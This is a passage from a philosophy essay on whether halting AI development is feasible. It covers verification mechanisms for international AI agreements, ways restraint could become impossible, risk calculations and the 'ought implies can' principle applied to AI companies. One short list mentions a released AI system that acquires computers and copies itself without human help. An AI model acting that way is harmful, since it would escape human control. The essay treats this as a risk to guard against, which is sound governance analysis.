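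The dispute about diachronic feasibility is partly about when an outcome counts as feasible. Wiens argues that an outcome is feasible now if people can reach it through a long series of steps, so it doesn't have to "become" feasible, and it makes no sense to talk of special duties to make it feasible. Silva's counterexample is same-sex marriage in the United States, where Silva says legalisation went from low feasibility in the 1980s to high feasibility in the 2010s. Support rose from 12.6% in 1988 to 54.9% in 2014, partly because younger generations replaced older ones. In 2017, 73% of Millennials were in favour, compared with 41% of people born between 1928 and 1945.

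Wiens and Silva can both be right if a judgement of feasibility specifies when it is made and the deadline for the outcome. Judged from 1988, legalisation by 1990 had almost no chance, but legalisation by 2015 had a better one. Judged from 2014, legalisation by 2015 was likely. Wiens is right that a route that already exists counts from the start, and Silva is right that the odds can change along the way. Silva's example concerns degrees of feasibility, though, whereas Wiens was discussing the binary kind. The duty to loosen soft constraints holds on either view. For Wiens, it would be a duty to take the first steps towards something already feasible.

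Silva shares Wiens's doubts about long-range judgements when the outcome is 500 years away, but he thinks people can sometimes design policies that work despite their ignorance of the next few decades. One example is a "sunrise law", which legislators pass now but which takes effect much later, when it will no longer affect its present opponents. He imagines an amendment to the US Constitution that would ban advertisements for meat starting 50 years from now. Such a law would work less well in Britain, where a simple majority could repeal it. Governments that refuse to limit AI today might accept a limit that starts later, but a delay of 50 years would be useless if dangerous systems arrive much sooner.

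*Making sense of feasibility constraints. An agent-centered account* raises a different objection to both theories, which is that they describe an agent's constraints from an outsider's point of view and so do little to help the agent decide how to act. This is a fair warning about how to use the formulas. An analyst can treat a government's decision to negotiate as another uncertain event, but the government itself has to decide whether to negotiate.

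### Checking that others have stopped

The most important time-limited constraint on a halt between rivals is probably verification, meaning ways for each side to check that the other is complying. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed what it would take to locate the chips used for AI, check that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and check that test results come from the right AI model. They list 37 mechanisms for locating chips alone. They assumed that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on evasion, and looked for measures that would make a banned training run take more than a hundred times as long.

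They rated each mechanism's feasibility and estimated how long it would take to design and put in place. "High" means they know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means the mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. "Low" means the project is either very difficult technically or especially intractable politically.

| Mechanism | Rating | Estimated time |
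|---|---|---|
| Register of who owns AI chips and where they are | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspection and continuous monitoring of chip factories | High | Under 1 year |
| Networking equipment that limits data flow between small groups of chips | High | 1–2 years |
| Re-running parts of a declared training run to check it | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust with secret information | Medium | 1–6 years |
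| Secure processors attached to AI chips in tamper-proof cases | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Software that blocks the operations needed for training | Low | 2–15 years |

All these ratings assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but across the major powers. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates. "High" therefore means that governments would know how to make a chip register if they badly wanted one, not that a halt is likely. The study provides evidence about hard constraints and suggests that few of them would last more than several years. It provides almost no evidence about whether governments will come to want a halt, which most of the soft constraints concern.

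The two kinds of constraint also affect each other. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the mechanisms they studied would need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors can count chips by hand and install cameras long before anyone has built a secure chip that reports its own location. But a government then has to tolerate foreign inspectors in its data centres, which makes the political constraint harder to satisfy. Better technology would let governments get the same assurance without needing as much goodwill.

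### How restraint could become harder

Soft constraints can also harden. In *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the researcher Peter Barnett asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later decided that they wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and takes as a model an agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. It would ban training above a set amount of computation, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would undermine the ban. The paper describes fifteen ways in which such an agreement could become costlier or impossible, in four groups:

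- Governments could lose track of the hardware. Smuggling and ordinary sales could spread chips too widely, more countries could learn to make them, or someone could defeat the monitoring.
- Limits on training could stop working. Developers could learn to train large models across many small clusters, or find methods that need far less computation. Attempts to restrict such research could fail.
- Somebody could train a catastrophically dangerous model, release or steal a copy, or let loose a system that can acquire computers and copy itself without human help.
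- Politics could turn against restraint. Society could come to depend on AI, or AI companies could gain more influence. States could refuse inspections or be unwilling to punish violations. A war or a change in the balance of power could end cooperation between the United States and China.

Barnett judges four of the fifteen developments reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. The five almost impossible to reverse are more efficient algorithms, new methods of building AI, and the three developments involving dangerous models. None of these five is political, but three of the four reversible developments are. These are one researcher's judgements, but they fit badly with the idea that a halt is impossible because states distrust each other. On Barnett's view, states could still overcome their distrust later, but they couldn't erase the knowledge of how to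 train a dangerous model cheaply.

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that training some dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, which inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding. At the slowest of these rates, the same job would take about 41 chips after five years. At the fastest, it would take fewer than three after two years, too few for inspectors to have a reasonable chance of finding them.

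A finished model is even harder to control. Training one may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, but running it can take only a few. The best downloadable models occupy about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and developers make many copies during training. Nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. An agreement needs to control only training until such a model exists, after which it would also have to control what people run, perhaps even on small clusters.

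Barnett thinks there are no clear points of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a system will be able to do until someone trains it. The paper therefore recommends acting early. Governments could track chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, require companies to report what their systems can do, and share information with rivals. These measures preserve the ability to stop AI development later without stopping it now. In practice, a duty to keep soft constraints from hardening would require preserving that ability.

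A well-verified halt may be impossible this year, but whether one is possible next year depends partly on what governments do now. Several of the mechanisms that Scher and Thiergart studied in 2024 needed up to two years of work, so governments that had begun at once might have them by now. In 2026, Barnett still described chip monitoring as needing to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

### What a small chance of success is worth

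An example with invented figures shows how scalar feasibility affects a decision. Suppose that building advanced AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Achieving a halt would cut this to 2%, with some danger remaining from secret projects. A failed attempt at a halt would raise it to 12%, perhaps because careful developers would lose time while careless ones carried on. If p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, then the risk from trying, in percent, is

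2p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 10p

Trying is safer than building when this is below 10, which means when p is above 20%. More generally, let b be the risk from building, h the risk after a successful halt and f the risk after a failed attempt. As long as a successful halt is safer than a failed one, trying lowers the risk when

p > (f − b)/(f − h) = (12 − 10)/(12 − 2) = 20%

For the two governments in the treaty example, p is 70% if both try, and trying reduces the risk to 5%. For one government acting alone, p is 14% and the risk from trying is 10.6%, slightly worse than building. That government has a reason not to try, but the halt was still an option it had to compare with building. If building carried an 11% risk and the other figures stayed the same, the threshold would fall to 10%, and trying with the same 14% chance would be less risky than building.

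Whether trying lowers the risk depends largely on what happens after a failure. If a failed attempt leaves the risk at 10%, the risk from trying is 10 − 8p percent, where p is the chance of success. Any chance above zero then lowers the risk, and a 5% chance lowers it to 9.6%. So a critic who objects that an attempt would probably fail also has to explain how failure would leave people worse off than if nobody had tried.

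Trying has costs too, and advanced AI might have protected people from other dangers. Suppose people would accept one extra percentage point of catastrophic risk to avoid the expense and disruption of the attempt. Suppose also that advanced AI would remove three points of risk from other sources, such as engineered pandemics. A successful halt forgoes that protection, so the total risk after a halt is 5%, not 2%. A failed attempt doesn't forgo it, because somebody builds the AI anyway. Counting the cost of the attempt as one point, trying now comes to

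1 + 5p + 12(1 − p) = 13 − 7p

This is below 10 only when p is above about 43%. If a failed attempt leaves the risk at 10%, the threshold is 20%.

If advanced AI would remove eight percentage points of other risk, a successful halt would leave total risk at 10%. Even a halt that was certain to succeed and had no other downsides would be no safer than building the AI. In that case, the objection is that a halt is undesirable, and its feasibility is irrelevant.

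The most feasible attempt may also not be the best one. Suppose a successful halt would leave a 2% risk of catastrophe. Threats of military force have a 50% chance of achieving a halt, but a 25% risk of catastrophe if they fail. Patient diplomacy has a 25% chance, with a 12% risk if it fails. Ignoring other effects, the overall risk is 13.5% with threats and 9.5% with diplomacy. Lawford-Smith's formula still ranks the threats higher, because it includes only the chance of success. Carey suggests that greater feasibility favours an option when all else is equal, but here the consequences of failure differ greatly. Anyone using the formula to make a decision has to take the chance of success and the consequences of failure from the same attempt.

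Diachronic feasibility changes the calculation again. On the original figures, the single government with a 14% chance should not attempt the halt today. But if two years of inspection research would raise its chance to 35%, an attempt at that point would carry a risk of 8.5%, 1.5 points lower than building. The research is worth doing if its drawbacks, including any danger that arises during the two years, are equivalent to less than 1.5 points of risk. If Barnett is right about algorithms, that danger could be considerable, and the government would do better to start the research before it is sure it wants a halt.

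Finally, people may not know whether a hard constraint exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an undiscovered obstacle makes a halt impossible, and that without the obstacle an attempt would succeed half the time. The overall chance of success is then 25%, which is above the original threshold, so attempting a halt would still be safer than building, with a risk of 9.5% rather than 10%.

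## "Ought implies can" and self-caused inability

Most moral philosophers accept the intuitive principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that people have no duty to do what they cannot do. If a halt to AI development is truly impossible for someone, that person has no duty to bring one about. Philosophers usually trace the principle to Immanuel Kant, who wrote that "duty commands nothing but what we can do". Defenders of the necessity claim need something like it to get from facts about feasibility to a conclusion about what they may do. But the principle is harder to defend when people have caused their own inability.

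### What the principle leaves open

A fuller statement is:

If A ought, at time t, to do X, then at t A can do X.

People mostly use "ought implies can" in its contrapositive form: if A cannot do X at time t, then it is not the case that A ought, at t, to do X. The two forms are logically equivalent, so nobody can consistently accept the principle and reject its contrapositive. A company relies on the contrapositive when it argues that it cannot stop its rivals and so has no duty to stop them.

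"Ought implies can" doesn't cover every use of "ought". The philosopher Mark Schroeder describes Luckless Larry, who has lost his family, his job and his health insurance and has just learned that he has kidney disease. If anyone ought to win the lottery, Larry ought to, in the sense that it would be good if he won, not that he has a duty to win. The philosopher Yishai Cohen divides duties into objective ones, which depend on the facts, and subjective ones, which depend on what a person has good reason to believe. A lifeguard who reasonably thinks she can reach a swimmer has a subjective duty to go, even if an unseen current makes the rescue impossible. Cohen therefore restricts the principle to objective duties.

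"Can" brings in all the disputes about feasibility. Brennan and Southwood defend a version in which "ought" implies "feasible", in their conditional sense of the word. (Whether people can excuse themselves by saying that they cannot bring themselves to try is a separate problem.)

A person can have a duty before the time comes to carry it out. If a borrower has a duty on Monday to return a book on Friday, "ought implies can" requires only that on Monday the borrower be able to return it on Friday.

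### Why philosophers accept it

One argument for "ought implies can" is that people think about their duties in order to decide what to do, and deciding to do something impossible is pointless. Southwood, in *"The Thing To Do" Implies "Can"* (2016), turns this into a short proof. Deciding to do something can be the right answer to the question of whether to do it only if the agent can properly ask that question. If the agent can't do the thing, the question lies outside what Southwood calls their deliberative jurisdiction. For example, someone can't properly ask whether to attend a wedding in New Zealand when cyclones have grounded every flight. An impossible action is therefore never "the thing to do".

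This claim differs from the principle about "ought" because, as Southwood points out, what to do and what one ought to do are different questions. A man who has firmly decided to spend his Christmas bonus on a car can still wonder whether he ought to give it to Oxfam, without reopening the decision. "Ought" implies "can" would follow if "you ought to do it" always implied "it is the thing for you to do", but Southwood is unsure whether it does. If it doesn't, his explanation for why the principle seems so obvious is that people mistake it for the true claim about what to do.

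The other main argument is that it is unfair to blame people for failing to do the impossible. On the traditional view, this is because inability cancels the duty, so they did nothing wrong. But it could also be that the duty remains and inability excuses people for not fulfilling it, in which case blame implies "can" although "ought" does not. The argument also doesn't cover people who deliberately make themselves unable to fulfill a duty, since blaming them seems fair.

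### The cinema and the burned book

In 1984, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong made the best-known case against the principle, using an example of someone who causes his own inability. At noon Adams promises to meet Brown at six. At five he goes to a cinema that is 65 minutes from the meeting place, so he can no longer get there in time. If "ought" entails "can", Adams no longer has a duty to meet Brown, and he ended that duty by going to the cinema. Yet if Adams telephones from the cinema at six, Brown could naturally reply that Adams ought to be there by now, even though Brown knows he can't be.

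Southwood imagines borrowing a friend's prized first edition of Newton's *Principia Mathematica* and deliberately burning it. He can no longer return the book, so the principle seems to imply that it is false that he ought to, which most people find absurd.

Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that "ought" only suggests "can" in conversation. When Brown advises Adams to do something, Adams will assume that Brown thinks he can do it, because otherwise the advice would be useless. The suggestion disappears when Brown is complaining. Southwood objects that this account is too weak. Suppose a cricketer has promised to open the bowling and breaks both legs the day before the match. It seems to follow that he no longer has a duty to bowl. But if "ought" merely suggests "can", his broken legs show at most that it would be odd to tell him he ought to bowl, not that it would be false.

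*'Ought Implies Can'* adds a linguistic objection. Speakers can normally cancel a conversational suggestion, as in "some of the guests have left, in fact all of them have". The paper argues that they can't reliably cancel the implication from "ought" to "can" in this way, and that hearers can't always work out "can" from "ought".

A defender of the principle can instead say that the duty lasts only until the person becomes unable to perform it. Suppose the borrower has to return the book on Friday and burns it on Monday. Until he burns it, he can return it on Friday and has a duty to, and he breaches that duty by burning it. Afterwards he has no duty to return that copy, but he has new duties to own up, apologise and pay, and perhaps to look for another first edition. Similarly, Adams went wrong by not setting off by 4:55. When Brown says at six that Adams ought to be there, the defender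 takes this to mean that he ought to have come. Carey argued in much the same way when replying to Southwood about blame.

This reply deals well with the burned book, but it implies that when the owner comes round on Friday, the borrower is not then failing in any duty to return it, which some people will find hard to accept. The reply also needs a duty that existed before the inability. A woman who sold her car last year has breached nothing if a neighbour needs a lift to hospital tonight. Some cases fall in between, such as a man who sees a flood coming and sells his boat the day before so that nobody can ask him to rescue them. A defender has to say that he breached an earlier duty not to dodge later ones, and it is hard to say how far ahead such a duty reaches. Southwood suspects, but doesn't argue, that every repair of the principle either fails to answer the complaint without special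 pleading or gives up inferences worth keeping.

### What people say when asked

Both sides appeal to what it is natural to say, and some researchers have tested this. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) reports eight experiments. In the first, 80 Americans read about Walter, who has promised to collect Brown from the airport. Half read that a serious car accident that day leaves him physically unable to go, and the other half read that clinical depression makes him psychologically unable to go. Participants chose among four descriptions, which combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". In the accident case, 80% chose "obligated but not able", as did 88% in the depression case, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

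Only 32% of those who read about depression agreed that Walter was "literally unable" to go, compared with 100% of those who read about the accident. But 12 of the 13 who did agree still chose "obligated but not able". In a second experiment, 160 people read about a playground safety worker who sees broken glass where children play barefoot, but can't pick it up because his legs are suddenly paralysed or he has a panic attack. Depending on the wording and the kind of inability, between 88% and 98% said that he had a duty to pick up the glass, or ought to, but was unable to. But participants tended not to blame Walter after the car accident. Their average agreement that he deserved blame was 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 7. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that common sense rejects "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can".

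Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, think the participants were only summarising the story, in which Walter acquires a duty and then loses the ability to fulfil it. The answer "obligated but not able" describes those two events in order. To test this, Kurthy and colleagues gave the car-accident story to 123 people and varied the wording of the answers.

| Answers offered | Obligated | Not obligated | People |
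|---|---|---|---|
| "Obligated, but not able" or "not obligated, and not able" | 88% | 12% | 41 |
| "Obligated, even if not able" or "not obligated, because not able" | 5% | 88% | 42 |
| "Not able, but obligated" or "not able, and not obligated" | 47.5% | 52.5% | 40 |

(The answers are shortened here, and the other 7% in the middle group said that Walter was able to go.) Changing a couple of conjunctions reversed the result. One could object that "because" suggests the principle to participants, although Kurthy and colleagues report that a later study ruled out distortion from this wording. The last row is a problem for everyone, since swapping the order of the clauses shouldn't change a settled view, yet almost half of the participants still said that Walter was obligated. In four further studies with a revised design, Kurthy and colleagues found that the great majority of people judged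 in line with the principle.

Walter did nothing to cause his accident, and fault affects whether people think someone ought to do what they can't. Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, varied whether the inability was the person's own fault. In the story, as described by Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon and can't get there, either because his car breaks down or because he chose not to leave in time. Most participants said that Adams ought to keep the promise only when he was to blame for being unable to.

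This fits the findings of Kurthy and colleagues better than it first seems. In both studies, people tend to drop the "ought" when the inability is nobody's fault, at least when the wording draws their attention to the connection between "ought" and "can". Kurthy and colleagues ask how far their results extend to inability that is someone's own fault, the kind relevant to a developer who raced. The principle as philosophers state it makes no exception for fault, so if ordinary speakers make one, they don't accept that principle.

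How strongly this counts against the principle depends on whether the principle is a conceptual or a moral claim. Henne and colleagues argue that if "can" is part of the concept of "ought", competent speakers shouldn't say that someone ought to do what they know he can't. If they do say it, that is evidence against the conceptual claim. It is much weaker evidence against a moral claim, such as that it would be unfair for people to have duties they can't fulfill, because a majority can be wrong about fairness. Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the studies of Adams's lunch, accepts in the Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016) that many people find such duties unfair, but thinks "that's the way morality is".

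The surveys also don't show how people are using "ought". Someone who says that Adams ought to keep his promise may be telling him what to do at noon, which would be pointless because he can no longer keep it, or may be blaming him for not having left. People's answers depended on whether Adams was at fault, which suggests that they were blaming him.

### Deciding and holding to account

In *Does "Ought" Imply "Feasible"?* (2016), Southwood bases a theory on this difference in use. He imagines a materialistic country called Pecunia, where redistributive taxes can't help the poor because most of the middle class can't bring themselves to work as hard for less money. Saying that the Pecunians ought to help the poor through such taxes seems unworldly, but denying it seems to let them off too lightly. Southwood thinks both reactions are right, because "ought" serves more than one practice.

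He compares this to choosing materials for a roof. Tiles and thatch are suitable and cardboard isn't, because a roof has to keep out the weather. Whether a claim about what someone ought to do is suitable likewise depends on what people use it for. People deliberate to settle how they will act by deciding how to act. A claim that someone ought to do something infeasible is useless for that, so in deliberation "ought" does imply "feasible". People criticize to hold people accountable for what they do, and a claim can serve that purpose even if the person can't now comply.

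Southwood thinks more familiar ways of dividing up "ought" don't explain both reactions. Many philosophers say feasibility limits prescriptions but not evaluations. But someone who says things would be better if Pecunia's poor had more money is describing something regrettable, whereas the critic thinks the Pecunians are acting wrongly. Others say feasibility limits what people ought to do all things considered but not what justice requires of them. Southwood argues elsewhere that this view gives an implausible picture of how feasibility relates to desirability.

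Southwood mentions two conditions that accountability may have, without deciding whether they are necessary. The person must be able to respond properly to criticism, and they must at some point have been able to take steps to avoid being in this position. He uses the philosopher David Estlund's example of Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road and is too selfish to bring himself to stop. Bill can still compensate his neighbours and enrol in anti-dumping classes, and he could easily have done something about his selfishness earlier. If we stopped criticising him because he can't bring himself to change, we would be failing to hold him to account.

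Southwood uses "feasible" here for what people can bring themselves to do. Bill would manage to stop if he tried, whereas the borrower has only ashes and can't return the book however hard he tries. But Southwood says his framework could be used for other senses of "feasible", and the borrower meets both conditions because he can apologise and pay, and he could have left the book on the shelf. So returning it is no longer something for him to decide, but the owner may still hold him to account by saying "you ought to return it".

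A defender who dates the duty would reject those words and say that the borrower ought to have returned the book. But the borrower should do the same things today on either view, and the owner has much the same complaint. The borrower can't argue on either view that he has nothing to answer for because he has no book to return. Bradley reaches a related conclusion in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* by holding that the meaning of "ought" varies with context. On Bradley's account, the principle seems compelling but is false in many contexts, so philosophers can't in general rely on it. AI companies also can't rely on it unless they say which "ought" they mean.

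### A developer that raced

In a hypothetical case, a company's main rivals offered three years ago to limit the size of their training runs if it did the same. At the time, inspectors could have found nearly all the large clusters of chips. The company refused, raced ahead, published methods that made training much cheaper, and released a powerful model for anyone to download. Copies are now on thousands of private computers, and the agreement its rivals offered would no longer contain the danger. The company says that a halt is infeasible and that it has to keep building to stay ahead of less careful developers.

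When deciding what to do next, the company may leave out both the old agreement and a recall of every copy of the model, because it can't bring about either. This is true even though the company is at fault, just as it makes no sense for the borrower to plan to return the book even though he is at fault.

The company should not exclude every kind of halt from its options. Southwood warns that people often judge one thing infeasible because something similar is. For example, they dismiss a carbon-neutral economy after showing only that one without higher petrol prices is infeasible. The company could make the same mistake by dismissing a halt because it can't have one that preserves its lead. It can still stop its own larger training runs, or propose to its rivals a limit on models more dangerous than the one it released. These may be bad ideas, but the company has to show that by comparing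 them with building the risky AI.

Spiekermann argues in *Political Feasibility is Political* that "ought implies can" applies to a particular individual at a particular time, while political theory mostly concerns groups and changes that may take generations. Which duties companies and other groups can have is a separate question, but the point about time applies even if a company counts as a single agent. A company that can't bring about a halt this month may still have a transitional duty to help make one possible later.

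The company also has to consider which options its next step would eliminate. If releasing another model would make a later halt impossible, the company can still choose not to release it, so "ought implies can" does not excuse the release. If it did, the company could keep eliminating safer options and then cite their absence to justify the next release.

Critics can hold the company to account for refusing the agreement and releasing the model, since it could have done otherwise. How much blame it deserves depends partly on what it knew. Southwood restricts this kind of criticism to agents who are well enough informed of the relevant facts. If the company's own researchers had warned that nobody could recall a released model, it deserves severe criticism. If it had good reason to think the model was harmless, it is more like the woman who sold her car before her neighbour fell ill. The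 company is also responsible only for its share, because its rivals may have raced as well.

The developer now has duties of repair that it can feasibly fulfill. It could tell governments exactly what the released model can do, help them detect dangerous uses of it, pay for research on inspections, and stop lobbying against limits on larger models. If it does none of this, critics can blame it for a present failure as well as a past one.

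The necessity claim is in a similar position. Recall the woman with a gun in her bag and an open door behind her. Suppose that, before the man with the knife reached her, she had locked the door and thrown away the key because she wanted a reason to shoot him. Once he reaches her, she can't walk away, and shooting may be the only way to save her life. But she can't justify the shooting as if she had simply been cornered. Similarly, the company may now have no less risky alternative, and building may even be the best choice it has left, but it would still have to answer to the people its AI endangers for the alternatives it took away. A legislature could therefore accept that nobody can recall the released model, plan accordingly, and still fine the company for releasing it.

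## Unwillingness offered as a reason why something cannot be done

A company that has released copies of its model cannot get them all back, however hard it tries. But when a company says it "cannot" stop training larger models, the obstacle is usually that its leaders don't want to. Its engineers could switch off the computers if the leaders told them to. Political philosophers disagree about whether unwillingness can ever release anyone from a duty.

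### From "won't" to "can't"

The fullest case that it cannot comes from David Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*. His target is the idea that a theory of justice must be false if human nature stops people from ever finding the motivation to do what it demands. He doesn't dispute that people are selfish by nature. He grants it for the sake of argument and asks why it should matter. His reasoning has five steps:

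1. Nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do.
2. The fact that people will not do something doesn't show that they are unable to do it.
3. A person is able to do something if they would tend to succeed if they tried and didn't give up.
4. People who cannot bring themselves to do something may still be able to do it in this sense, because they fail only by not trying or by giving up.
5. So being unable to bring oneself to do something does not, by itself, cancel a duty to do it.

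Estlund accepts step 1 only for the sake of argument. Step 2 is hard to deny, since people often fail to do easy things. The words "tend to" in step 3 exclude luck. You might happen to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, but that doesn't count as being able to draw it.

Estlund also supports the conclusion directly with the case of Bill, who is too selfish to stop dumping his rubbish by the road. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that his selfishness exempts him. The argument covers only ordinary motives like Bill's. Estlund leaves open whether "clinical" conditions such as addictions, phobias and compulsions cancel duties, so the swimmer with a phobia of jellyfish is not a counterexample.

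Estlund imagines people queuing for a moral verdict on their conduct. Bill pleads that he is selfish by nature, but this doesn't excuse him, nor does it excuse Nina behind him or Kim behind her. Even if the queue contained every human being, each plea would be just as weak. An AI developer that says "no company in our position would stop" is likewise appealing to how many others share its unwillingness. Estlund adds that if natural selfishness could cancel a duty to be less selfish, natural cruelty could cancel the duty not to be cruel, which is absurd.

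A duty can still ask too much. Estlund discusses a scheme of justice in which people earn as much as they can and taxes then make all incomes equal. Taken literally, it would forbid parents to read bedtime stories to their children unless doing so raised their earnings. He accepts that this may be too demanding. If it is, the reason is that time with one's children is worth protecting, not that most parents insist on it. A developer can similarly object that a halt demands too much, but it then has to defend the value of what it would lose.

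Reluctance can also excuse someone for failing in a duty without removing the duty. Estlund imagines a person who could save several lives by crossing a high glass bridge but is too afraid of heights to step onto it. The fear makes them less blameworthy, but they still ought to have crossed. The excuse is much weaker if they would have crossed to save a cat, or if they would have crossed only for people of their own race. Similarly, if a developer said that competition made a three-month pause for safety tests unthinkable, the excuse would be weaker if the developer had ever delayed a model that long to make it cheaper to run.

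Estlund (2020) keeps to this view in *Replies to critics*, pointing out that if justice were only what is required given how people will in fact behave, a society with the institutions best suited to intractable, vicious racists would be just. But he is defending principles about what people ought to do, and he considers practical proposals worthless if they ignore how people will behave. His argument could therefore show that developers ought to stop even though they won't, but not that a government should plan on the assumption that they will stop.

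### Trying in good faith

Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, objects that "try and not give up" covers very different cases. Danny starts writing a book but stops after a week because it is hard work and he can't be bothered to continue. Claudia works on hers for a year before giving up out of despair and lack of confidence, and the same thing happens with several later books. Wiens thinks Danny may well be able to write a book but Claudia is unable to. He therefore revises step 3: people are able to do something if they would tend to succeed given repeated attempts in good faith. On this definition, some failures of motivation are inabilities, and if "ought" implies "can", people have no duty to do what those inabilities prevent.

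Wiens then argues that a person is unable to do something if they are *unlikely enough* to find the motivation. He imagines all the possible situations in which Claudia keeps trying. She is able to write a book if she would finish at least one in 75% of them, but not if she would finish one in only 5%. (The figures are illustrative.) It follows that even an ideal theory of justice has to take account of the motivation people are likely to have.

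Wiens's political example is a country whose dictator would fall if 2% of the population joined a sustained protest, though nobody knows this. Maggie is typical of the most committed 2%. She resolves to tell her husband that she wants to organise a protest, and later to tell her closest friend, but each time she is so afraid for her family that she says nothing. Wiens concludes that Maggie is unable to join an opposition movement and that, since too few people are braver than she is, her society is unable to become a democracy.

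Estlund (2015), in *Reply to Wiens*, answers with two cases. Tal gives up his law practice to write a book, works hard at it for months, and then reluctantly goes back to law. It seems wrong to say that he was unable to write the book. Janna believes, correctly, that she ought to keep her money out of apartheid South Africa. She holds out for a long time, forgoing tens of thousands of dollars that she can afford to lose, but finally invests there. She made a serious effort, so on Wiens's definition she was unable to keep her money out and had no duty to.

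Estlund compares Maggie to someone on a very tall ladder. People on the lower rungs are reluctant to climb further but could. Higher up, fear may stop them from thinking straight, and then they are unable to. If Maggie's fear is the milder kind, she can speak, though the danger may be so great that she has no duty to.

Wiens (2016), in *Rejoinder to Estlund*, replies that Tal changed his mind after weighing costs and benefits, whereas Claudia still thinks that writing a book is the best thing she could do. The definition could be amended to count Tal as able. Wiens also thinks that Janna's case settles nothing, because people's views about her duty depend on whether they already think she was able to hold out. He points out that Estlund has never shown that his condition is enough for ability, which may also require the motivation needed to try.

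That last point is a good one, and neither side seems to win the dispute about Janna. But AI developers gain very little from it. A company that compares the profits from continuing with the losses from a halt, and continues, is like Tal, whom Wiens is willing to call able. A company that has never tried to halt has no failed attempts to cite. A developer would have the strongest case if it had paused several times and its leaders had lost their nerve each time a rival released a model, while still believing that they ought to wait.

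Even that company might not be excused. Wiens has to explain why people who sincerely struggle against cruel impulses, and fail, still have a duty not to be cruel. Following the philosopher Peter Graham, he suggests that "ought implies can" may apply to duties to do something but not to duties to refrain. Estlund replies that Graham called this idea highly speculative, and that people can also be cruel by standing by. But if the suggestion is right, being unable to halt would not release the developer from a duty to halt, because halting is a form of refraining.

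### The kidnapper's argument

In 1988 the British government cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Its defenders said that talented people would work harder and that the poorest would benefit. The philosopher G. A. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, grants these facts and asks how the argument sounds when a rich person makes it to a poor one. He starts with an easier case:

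- Children should be with their parents.
- This kidnapper will not return the child unless the parents pay.
- So the parents should pay.

This may be good advice from a friend of the family, but it is disgraceful from the kidnapper, even though the premises are just as true, because he is the one who makes the second premise true. The parents can ask anyone for evidence that he won't return the child, but they can also ask him why he won't, and he has no decent answer.

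Cohen turns this into an "interpersonal test", which an argument for a policy passes only if any member of society could use it to justify the policy to any other member. The argument fails if a speaker would be asked for a justification that other speakers wouldn't be asked for, and couldn't give it. When the rich say they will work less if the tax goes back up, the poor can ask why, given that the rich would still be much better off than them.

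The rich might answer that they are unable to work as hard for less. Cohen thinks there is little truth in this, and that any there is comes from habit and a sense of entitlement. He concedes to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler that he hasn't proved it. Some runners need competition to run their fastest, and money might similarly draw out effort that nobody can summon at will. Cohen also accepts that overworked surgeons have a good answer if working as hard for less would leave them worse off than other people, and that everyone may favour their own interests to some extent.

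Speakers can hide their part in making a premise true by using the third person. Cohen noticed that British academics who wanted higher pay warned that "academics will go abroad", rather than "we'll go abroad", even when they were themselves thinking of leaving. The poor may have to take the choices of the rich as given, but Cohen says the rich "cannot treat their own choices as objective data".

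The test has limits. An argument can fail it and still have true premises and a sensible conclusion, and parents often should pay.

### Who says that developers will not stop

A similar argument about AI has two premises: people should be as safe from AI as possible, and safer courses are unavailable because developers will not stop. The conclusion is that the public should let the more careful developers build it. The force of this argument depends heavily on who makes it, as the examples of four hypothetical speakers show.

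If the head of an AI company makes this argument to legislators, the legislators can ask why the company won't stop. "Because developers won't" doesn't explain a developer's own refusal. The executive may protest that this is a warning, not a threat. Cohen mentions a distinction under which someone is only warning if they would act the same way without the leverage they gain by announcing it. But under that distinction, a kidnapper who likes children and would prefer to keep this one is only warning the parents. A better answer is that the company's rivals wouldn't stop either, but this changes the premise to "the *other* developers will not stop".

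A rival can make the same argument about the first company, and the two can go on like this indefinitely. Cohen describes a similar standoff from 1991. The generals in Moscow might tell Lithuania's independence leaders to give up, because otherwise the army would intervene and there would be bloodshed, and the Lithuanians might tell the generals to stay out, because otherwise they would persist, with the same result. Each side treats its own intention as a fact the other must adjust to. Two AI companies that argue this way have each given the other a reason to continue, but neither has justified its own refusal to stop. A company that sincerely offers to stop if its rival does is no longer treating its own refusal as fixed.

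The government in this example trains no frontier models, but it could pass a law limiting the use of large data centres if they are on its territory. Developers there "will not stop" partly because the government doesn't make them, and citizens can ask why it doesn't. A government with no AI industry and little influence abroad is more like the family friend. Under Harold Wilson, British politicians defended some economic policies by pointing to how the "gnomes of Zurich", meaning international bankers, would otherwise react. Cohen says that nobody would have thought it appropriate for the government to ask those bankers to behave differently, because they were foreign. Ministers who talk this way about companies in their own country are treating fellow citizens as if they were foreigners too.

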